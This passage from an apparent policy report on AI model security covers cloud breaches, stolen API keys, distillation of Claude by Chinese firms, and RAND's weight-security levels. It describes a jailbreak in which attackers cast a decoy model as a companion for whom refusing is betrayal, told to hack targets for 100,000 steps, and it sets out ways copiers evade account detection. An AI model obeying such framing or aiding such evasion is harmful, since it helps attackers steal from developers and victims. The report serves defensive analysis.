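
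The later breach began on 23 October, when someone broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later they used this access to reach those machines and run software on them. Bloomberg's sources said the intruders could read tens of thousands of files. In its statement of 9 November, Fireworks listed billing data, datasets and model weights among the losses, according to the Russian business site Инк and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*.

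The mention of weights is notable because no thefts of weights had been confirmed up to December 2025. Fireworks mainly serves open models, which anyone can download, so the valuable weights were presumably versions that customers had adapted with their own data. Bloomberg's account also mentions partially built models. If Fireworks' statement is right, the theft harms those customers but gives no one new access to a frontier model.

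Three well-known customers have described what they lost:

- **Uber** lost drivers' names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Filings with American states had accounted for nearly 7,900 people by 15 November, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*. Two days later Инк gave a figure of almost 150,000.
- **Notion**, which makes software for shared notes and documents, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant from fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts carried no names, but they included whatever users had typed, which could mean passwords or API keys.
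- **Cursor**, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks an access key. The attackers got hold of the key, found further credentials in the data it exposed, and used those to publish a malicious extension, an add-on of the kind that users install.

Of the three cases, Cursor's is the most useful to anyone guarding a restricted model, because the attackers used one stolen key to find others. A company that cancels only the key it knows was stolen may leave the others working.

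Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on 24 October, the day the intruders arrived, but Notion heard about it only on the evening of 2 November. Notion initially believed that the breach had affected only artificial test data. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion disconnected from Fireworks on the morning of 3 November, received a warning about real customer records on 6 November, and had a confirmed list on 8 November, 15 days after the break-in.

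The intruders' motive is uncertain. Fireworks believes they may have meant to sell access to language models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

### A market in other people's accounts

A few years ago, people who stole access to AI models often gave it away. Dark Reading described a user called Discodtehe who took OpenAI keys from code on Replit in 2023 and claimed to have found more than 1,000 that worked. He shared the access for free with an online community of over 800 members, who ran up charges on the key owners' accounts.

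By 2026 the trade had become more professional. Greig reports findings from researchers at Google and its incident response firm Mandiant, who call the hijacking of a company's access to large language models "LLMjacking". Some groups now specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to others to resell. Mandiant has dealt with several cases in 2026, at banks and other financial companies, retailers, technology companies and transport firms in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some cases fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

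Other thieves look for models that need no key. In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a decoy server that posed as an AI service with no password. Help Net Security reports that it received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying out stolen API keys, or searching for configuration files, which often contain such keys.

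We can't tell from those numbers how many thieves there were, because one attacker can send requests from many addresses. Symantec's researchers saw what they took to be the same operators return from a different one. We also can't tell how often attackers get past a password, because the decoy didn't have one. The decoy is good evidence, however, that strangers will find an AI service left open by mistake, and that being unknown won't protect a small organisation.

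One group sent the decoy all its instructions, believing that a real model would carry them out. They told the model to scan the internet for targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. To prevent refusals, the group told the model that reading files full of keys was ordinary development work, and cast it as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal. Symantec never let a model act on the instructions, so its experiment didn't test whether a commercial model would have obeyed. If the plan had worked, the group would have used one victim's model to steal credentials from others.

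The decoy itself lost nothing, and it cost its owner only the expense of running it. Real victims are less likely to be watching.

### When nobody notices for two weeks

A developer can record, limit and cut off stolen access to its model, and the developer's safeguards usually stay on. These protections applied to the access held by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, but a thief still used one of its keys for three weeks.

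METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, on a personal cloud server. The app, largely written by an AI, was supposed to make visitors log in through Google, but a flaw silently disabled the login. An attacker, who probably found the server in public lists of newly registered websites, asked one of the agents for its API key and received it.

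Over the next three weeks the thief used credits worth about $600,000. METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its staff regularly ran huge tests and were used to strange error messages.
- Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding the usage limit.
- The developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on such a key.

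METR therefore did not lose the money directly, but most small organisations pay for their own use. A three-person firm in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. In February 2026 a thief used the firm's API key to run up $82,314 in charges in roughly two days, equal to 38 years of its normal spending. The firm asked Google for relief but had not received any by 5 March, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

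| Victim | How long the thief had access | Value of the use | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in Mexico | About 2 days | $82,314 | About $41,000 |
| METR | 3 weeks | About $600,000 | About $29,000 |

At these rates, two weeks would cost between $400,000 and $580,000. The Mexican case also suggests that noticing within two days is too slow for a very small firm unless something limits how much a thief can spend in that time.

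A victim can cancel a key only after learning it was stolen, and the company that lost it may be slow to tell them. Notion waited nine days to hear from Fireworks. In the Vercel case, Trend Micro cites a public report of a leaked-credential alert that came before Vercel disclosed the breach. OpenCode told its customers within about a day, which may partly explain why most of the losses they reported were in the hundreds of dollars.

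Safeguards also can't be relied on to limit what a thief does with a stolen key, because some keys give access to models without them. METR's stolen key worked only for models that anyone could buy access to, so the thief faced the ordinary restrictions. But METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. In May, attackers tried to get into its systems by using stolen passwords, scanning its new services and sending its staff deceptive messages. Someone had warned METR that the attackers seemed to be after money and might want access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they had succeeded.

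Suppose such a thief had obtained an approved account for Mythos Preview and used it for two weeks at the same rate as METR's thief. At list price, the $400,000 would have paid for between 32 and 160 attempts at AISI's simulated network. The model's success rate of 3 in 10 implies roughly 10 to 48 complete takeovers. This estimate is crude because real networks may have defenders, and Anthropic might well notice a sudden burst of hacking from an approved customer sooner than METR noticed its missing credits.

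A thief with stolen access could search for flaws at a modest pace and look like the customer, because an approved security team is supposed to do the same work. Anthropic could cut off the access as soon as it discovered the theft, but the thief would still have the list of flaws they had already saved.

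## How outputs are copied through accounts that look legitimate

A company can copy a model's abilities by opening accounts, asking a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it doesn't require the model's weights or someone else's API key. When a competitor does it without permission, the developer sees only what looks like ordinary customer use.

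### From saved answers to a second model

Distillation trains one model, usually called the student, to imitate another, called the teacher. The copier writes questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, perhaps discarding the bad ones. It then trains the student on the answers it kept. For each token in an answer, the training software calculates how likely the student was to write that token next, then slightly adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

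Training a model on another model's outputs can take a modest number of examples. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with another OpenAI model to assemble 10,750 examples in two languages, then used them to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is paying for an expensive answer once and reusing it.

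A teacher model can also set tasks for a student model and grade its attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts it traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade work against set criteria, which provides the scores for this kind of training. The accounts also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, because a student model usually learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

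Distillation doesn't give the copier the teacher's weights. The student model has its own weights, and may differ from the teacher in size and architecture. Extracting exact weights through an API is more like solving equations. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every possible token, and someone who collects enough of those scores can in principle work backwards to the table. In this way, ordinary API access can reveal a small part of a model's weights, as RAND reported for several OpenAI models. The recovered part is nearly exact but can't answer a question by itself, whereas a distilled student is a working model that only imitates the teacher.

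The copy learns to imitate the original model only on what the copier's questions covered. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Safeguards don't carry over automatically either. If the copier never asks for anything the original would refuse, the saved answers contain no refusals for the copy to learn from. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to keep its protections against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, but the copier can train the copy to refuse such requests, and Anthropic's post doesn't report testing any of the copies.

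### Anthropic's counts

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to senators and White House officials. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* describes the letter, and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the campaign's dates as 22 April to 5 June.

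| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks |

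The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days. A busy office worker could easily send that many, so a daily limit that honest customers could tolerate would not have stopped the campaign.

Anthropic says it has high confidence in the February attributions. It compared internet addresses and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are specific claims, and Anthropic says other companies saw the same activity in some cases, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and uses the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

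The counts are also a poor measure of how much each firm gained. DeepSeek made fewer than 1 per cent of the exchanges reported in February, but even that was 30 times the number of o1 answers in the Shanghai project.

Other American developers have made similar accusations but given fewer figures. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions OpenAI, and Yusuf Mahmood added Google and xAI in written testimony to a House committee in April. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about copying attempts, according to Eastland.

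### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

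The advisory is more specific than earlier government statements because it lists which models each firm allegedly copied and for what purpose, but the lists raise some doubts. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, for which Anthropic offers separate evidence, but they are good reasons not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

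The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on "significant" data extracted from Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 hands risky queries to a weaker model, so a copier who asked it to attack software would mostly collect the weaker model's answers. The copier could still copy Fable's ordinary programming skill and may be able to develop skills similar to the restricted ones from it, because a model that is better at understanding code is probably also better at finding flaws in it.

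### Breach of contract or theft

None of the six firms responded immediately to the advisory, and Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter in June, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a normal, neutral technique, in a statement translated in *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026). It also said that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

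A customer who trains a competing model on answers they paid for breaks a promise in the developer's terms of use. They can lose the account and perhaps face a claim for damages, but they are not a thief, because the developer sold the answers rather than keeping them secret, and it still has its model. Reuters states flatly that distillation is not illegal.

In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some ways of collecting outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but promised nothing concrete. By mid-October, Washington had not put any of the firms on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

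"Theft" is an awkward word for training on someone else's text, because the developers do this themselves. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and Anthropic's defence is fair use. The two disputes differ legally because the publishers rely on copyright, while Anthropic complains mainly of false accounts and broken terms. Deception is the more convincing part of Anthropic's complaint, because a company that opens 25,000 false accounts to get around a ban has done something worse than break a contract term, whatever it does with the answers. If it uses stolen keys, as OpenCode suspected after its breach, the keys' owners also have a complaint.

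### How false customers get in

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Copiers get around this through a grey market of proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations". A proxy passes a customer's request on to the developer, who sees the proxy's account and internet address instead of the customer's. Aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models through one account, can have the same effect because some automatically hide information about their users.

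One reselling network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copiers' questions with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The agencies add that copiers' software switches automatically to another route when a developer blocks one, and tests the answers for signs that the developer has begun to tamper with them.

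Copiers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription usually has a flat monthly price based on one person's use, so a team that uses it to the limit can pay much less per answer than it would through the API.

### How developers look for them

A single request seldom reveals copying. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as any customer might. The request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Developers therefore look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the links were shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing.

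Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies' warning signs include round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and sudden changes in identifying information. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks. These checks can stop someone from inventing 1,000 customers, but they are less useful against a reseller who pays 1,000 real people to open accounts.

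Neither Anthropic's post nor Help Net Security's report gives the share of copiers that these methods catch, or the share of honest customers they wrongly flag. The second figure matters a great deal because honest customers are so numerous that even a low error rate can flag many of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a million accounts, of which 25,000 are false, and that its system catches 90 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 copiers and 9,750 honest customers, so about 30 per cent of the flagged accounts would be honest. If only 2,500 accounts were false, that share would be more than 80 per cent.

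The agencies suggest that developers subtly alter answers to suspected copiers, limit how much reasoning they show, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against copiers, who would otherwise open new accounts, but it could harm an honest customer flagged by mistake more than a ban would. A small software company that used the model to check its code might receive poorer answers, miss a flaw and never learn why. The agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses, but Help Net Security mentions no such notice for ordinary customers.

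Some defences don't require the developer to decide which customers are honest. Differential privacy adds controlled noise to the model's outputs so that they reveal less, though it can make answers less accurate for everyone. Another defence, which Zhou says Anthropic introduced in October, stops customers from editing a conversation's history. An API customer's software typically sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, and a copier can rewrite it to draw out reasoning the model would not otherwise show. Most honest customers would probably not notice this restriction, but it might break some unusual products.

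### Why suspicion falls on small customers

Someone copying a model's outputs can hide behind a small reseller. The reseller passes on other people's requests, so heavy and varied traffic at all hours is normal, and the developer may know only the reseller's name. Even an honest reseller can be used this way, because a copier can spread its questions over several resellers so that each sees only harmless requests from a paying customer.

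A start-up is useful to a copier because nobody expects it to have a history. A copier posing as a bank would have to explain why the bank's staff had never heard of the account. A new company with a plain website and two employees is much easier to invent, and a real one may be willing to sell its access if it runs short of money. Anthropic says false accounts most often came through its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

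These are also common ways for honest small organisations to get access. Many of these organisations would set off the agencies' alarms too. A start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular may go from almost no usage to its maximum in a day. Its software may run around the clock, and its two founders may pay for several accounts with one card. An established company could settle any doubts with audited accounts, a long record of paid bills and a contract negotiated by its lawyers, but a volunteer software project may not even be a registered company.

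Anthropic's tighter checks are a reasonable response to the abuse it found, but they mostly burden applicants who have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many it delays or turns away. An applicant wrongly refused access to a restricted model may lose the tool that would have found its security flaws. The developer suffers little of that harm but would be blamed for admitting someone who copied the model's outputs, so it will probably refuse applicants when in doubt.

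### Approved customers who break the rules

Identity checks can't stop misuse by customers who are honest about who they are. An approved security team might test systems it has no permission to attack, or one of its members might use the account for a private project. The member of the Discord group who reportedly shared a contractor's access to Mythos Preview didn't need a false name, and neither did the customer's employee who leaked Mistral's model in 2024. The Mistral case is better documented because the company's chief executive confirmed it.

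Well-known companies also train on competitors' outputs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Engadget doesn't say whether xAI obtained them through accounts in its own name. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a code editor company that Musk's SpaceX had bought. Cursor had been a legitimate customer, but the sale put it under a competitor's control. A developer that checks customers only when it first grants them access could miss such a change.

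An approved account is especially valuable to a copier, who can use it to get answers that the public version of the model blocks. Copying a restricted model on the scale of the Alibaba campaign would be difficult, since millions of requests would stand out among a few hundred customers. Copying a narrow skill might take far fewer requests. At Mythos Preview's list price, 5,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $6,250, not counting the questions. An approved security team could easily spend that much on ordinary work, so neither the bill nor the number of requests would expose the copier. However, nobody has shown that so few examples would transfer much skill at attacking software, and the Shanghai project worked with a different kind of task.

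## What security developers would need

Someone with an approved account can copy some of a restricted model's capabilities, but someone who steals the weights gets all of them at once, including any that the filters blocked. RAND's 2024 study proposes five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one of five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

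| Level | Whom it should stop | What marks the step up | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Standard commercial protection: encrypted weights, a second factor at login, software updates within two weeks | Possibly one person |
| SL2 | Lone professionals, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt (OC2) | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, break-in tests by an outside firm | A qualified team on call day and night, in-house or hired |
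| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider programme, two independent layers of defence | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | About 100 people |
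| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | Complete isolation or special tamper-proof hardware, eight independent layers | As for SL4, plus a team that hunts for unknown flaws |

### The ordinary levels

A company gets much of SL1 by buying modern computers and renting servers from a large cloud provider. RAND advises organisations at this level to use established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

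At SL2, the developer removes the weights from people's laptops and stores them only on servers that control and record access. It keeps the decryption keys in a separate system, and either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. These steps have to come early because later protections depend on knowing where the copies are. Guards around a data centre are little use if a researcher has left a second copy on a forgotten machine. The security team also reviews every new supplier.

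SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A developer could implement every SL2 measure and still have its model stolen by an unhappy engineer.

### SL3: using the weights without being able to copy them

A developer at SL3 assumes that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through a flaw nobody else knows about. It therefore stops even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. Researchers instead send their work to a program that runs the model for them and returns the results.

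That program needs careful design, because a user who can look up one weight by its position can repeat the request until they have all of them. RAND suggests three arrangements. The security team can approve a narrow interface, such as one that accepts text and returns text. It can let researchers run any code they like on a closed server but limit how much data comes out. Or it can give them a room whose computers have no outside connection, and let no storage device in or out. Much of the software that researchers now use to debug models or study their inner workings would break these rules because it reads all the weights, so SL3 would slow some safety research as well as product development.

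How well a closed server protects a model's weights depends on the limit on data leaving it. RAND suggests that this data should total less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights each year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the first limit.

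With that quota, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove the model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy may still work well. At a tenth, the intruder would need two months, so the quota is a poor defence against somebody who has taken over the accounts, though it is a good one against a single researcher.

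RAND would let at most 100 people use the closed server, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. At least two would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody could override this requirement. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

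The insider programme consists of background checks for all employees, screening every six months for those with sensitive access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is worth encouraging, but it would have given no warning in the other cases, so RAND emphasises interfaces that don't rely on anyone's honesty.

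SL3 also requires every supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, which is demanding for a small contractor. The unapproved users of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly got in through a contractor's access. They could only use the model, but their success suggests that even a leading developer struggles to hold its suppliers to its own standard.

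### SL4 and SL5: states

RAND no longer trusts software at the most critical points when the attackers are intelligence agencies, so at SL4 the developer caps outgoing data with hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity. RAND suggests a maximum of about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but says the figure needs more research. For a two-terabyte model, the cap is roughly 3 kilobytes, or 540 English words, a second. Stealing the whole model at that rate would take 20 years, and stealing a usable tenth of it would take two.

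That limit allows about 62 million tokens of answers a day, which a few dozen security teams may or may not exceed. The developer of a busier model could run many isolated sites, each with its own copy of the model and allowance, but an intruder who got into several sites could combine their allowances.

At SL4, the servers that hold the weights do nothing else and are kept in guarded rooms where nobody may bring a phone or laptop. Simple, specialised chips handle every outside connection and can pass on little more than requests to the model. Changes to the code around the weights wait at least 24 hours so that other staff can spot malicious ones. The developer vets its investors and lets its security team overrule product managers and executives. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do the most damage to productivity and working culture.

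At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where it needs them to serve users. No more than 50 gigabytes of data a month may leave the network, and only after several people have approved it. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works there alone, and data can't be recovered if staff lose the decryption key. A model on such a network can't answer customers, so RAND would keep the copies that serve them in special hardware, which it did not believe anyone had built.

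RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It defines SL5 cautiously, as security that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most of the top operations.

### Benchmarks rather than a standard

RAND calls these lists benchmarks and warns that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, partly because the evidence can't support a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the basic requirements of SL4 and SL5. They also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a level than on which mattered most. A company could therefore complete nearly all of a list and still omit the most important measure.

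Such rules could let each organisation set its own security requirements, as general security frameworks increasingly do, or give every organisation a fixed list. Organisations that set their own requirements end up with very different ideas of what is secure. That is acceptable when only their own money is at stake, but less so when a theft could harm everyone else. A fixed list avoids this problem, but staff may work through it and neglect the weak points of their own system. RAND leans towards the list but wants security teams to adapt it.

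The levels work best as a rough test. A developer that falls short on many items of SL3 probably can't stop a crime syndicate, but one that lacks two or three may have equivalent measures in their place. The scale does not specify which level a given model needs. In July 2026 RAND extended the approach to research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five "insight security levels", based mainly on limiting how much know-how any one person or system holds.

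### What Anthropic promises

Leading developers publish their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on how much protection a model needs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), and the third level, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic, the security half of ASL-3 protects weights against attackers who do not work for a state. The company listed its planned measures in October 2024, and Anthropic (2026) still publishes the list with the policy's history. It called the list non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

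| | SL3 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Covered | Covered, except sophisticated insiders and those a state has compromised |
| Staff access to weights | Copy-resistant interfaces, with a limit on the number of people | Research tools without direct access to weights; temporary permission that more than one person approves |
| Outgoing data | Limits on some kinds of research access; hardware limits only from SL4 | Controls on outgoing bandwidth |
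| Outside tests | A well-funded expert team with employee logins | Outside experts who simulate insiders and compromised software suppliers |
| Decoys | Fake weights that raise an alarm, though many experts doubt they work | Fake weights that raise an alarm |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's SL3 are close, except that ASL-3 excludes some insiders and SL3 does not. Until May 2025, ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. ASL-3 still covers an ordinary employee who tries to copy the files, but it may not cover a skilled engineer who knows how theft is detected, and who is more dangerous.

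Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do if its security falls short. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards.

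Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections by itself. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only for the industry as a whole, in two cases: when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and when a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone.

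It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is a serious argument about pausing development, but it is weaker when applied to guarding weights, because a developer that stops thieves from taking its model also keeps its lead. The argument still has some force against the most demanding parts of SL4, which would slow a company's researchers while its competitors worked freely, but it has little force against background checks or two-person approval.

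None of the four thresholds in the policy's main table covers skill at attacking software, which is Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos. This gap may have little effect on Mythos's security today, because the same staff and systems probably guard all of Anthropic's leading models. But if the next version were much better at hacking and no better at biology or AI research, the table would not require stronger security.

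To defend against the most capable attackers, Anthropic has committed in its policy to "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that it had chosen two projects and begun work by April. Funding this research is sensible, since RAND thought SL5 would need technology that did not exist, but the research will not protect models until it succeeds.

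### How the frameworks scored

Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria and grouped them into four areas. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

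Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so missing technology does not explain most of the gap between the median and a decent score.

Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", along with filters against misuse and other evidence that a model is safe. The median score for the whole area was 21 per cent, and the combined best practice reached 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development. Companies also tended to promise protections without specifying them in advance, so nobody can test those promises until it is too late.

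The scores rate written frameworks rather than security in practice, so a company with a detailed framework that it ignored would score well. The scoring also involves judgement, and it gives more credit for making a commitment than for the quality of the measure behind it. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it does not show whether the new policy is better or worse.

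### Law and outside checks

Legislators have started to rely on these frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which obliges them to supply their frameworks to the AI Office.

The code requires each signatory to state which attackers it means to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. Signatories must also keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, encrypt the copies, harden the software staff use to access them, and guard against insiders, though they may use alternatives that achieve the same aims. Most of this corresponds to SL2 and SL3. The code covers state attackers only under a general category of other attackers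 the developer expects, but the developer of a leading model could hardly claim that it expects no state attackers.

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own promises, the law may also encourage them to make fewer promises or keep them vague. Anthropic addresses the law in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a breach of the framework that the law enforces.

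Anthropic also invites some outside scrutiny. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this review does not cover results. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, with sensitive parts removed, that describes its protections. It must show a fuller version to an outside reviewer only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the deletions are so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusions. A trust that helps govern the company can request further reviews.

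The reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticism. The policy requires expertise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities but does not mention computer security, so a reviewer could meet every condition and still be unable to tell whether the weights were safe from a crime syndicate.

Methods for such checks are also immature. *AI Security Priorities* reports that experts ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among the field's tasks. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. But the ranking came from a wider group of experts, and developers' assurances would be more credible if someone independent had tested them.

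Any statement about the level a developer has reached is therefore an informed guess. RAND did not rate individual companies, although many of its experts believed that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Judging by its published measures, Anthropic is aiming for roughly SL3 against outsiders and somewhat less against insiders. A developer that serves the public from ordinary cloud data centres is unlikely to have reached SL4, because RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could provide it.

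### When the weights are on someone else's premises

Sometimes the developer wants another organisation to run the model. The host might be a cloud company that serves it to customers, or a customer that can't send its data outside, such as a defence ministry or a hospital. The host's copy of the weights then has to be as secure as the developer's own. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security, because a thief needs to steal only one copy.

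The requirements on the host rise steeply with the security level. A standard cloud data centre is good enough for SL2. At SL3, the host must keep the weights on machines that no other organisation uses, and any cloud network involved must be reserved for sensitive data. At SL4, the host needs at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and RAND suspected that only a specially tailored cloud service could meet all the requirements. RAND also rules out any third-party access to the weights at SL4, which on a plain reading excludes an ordinary copy in a customer's server room.

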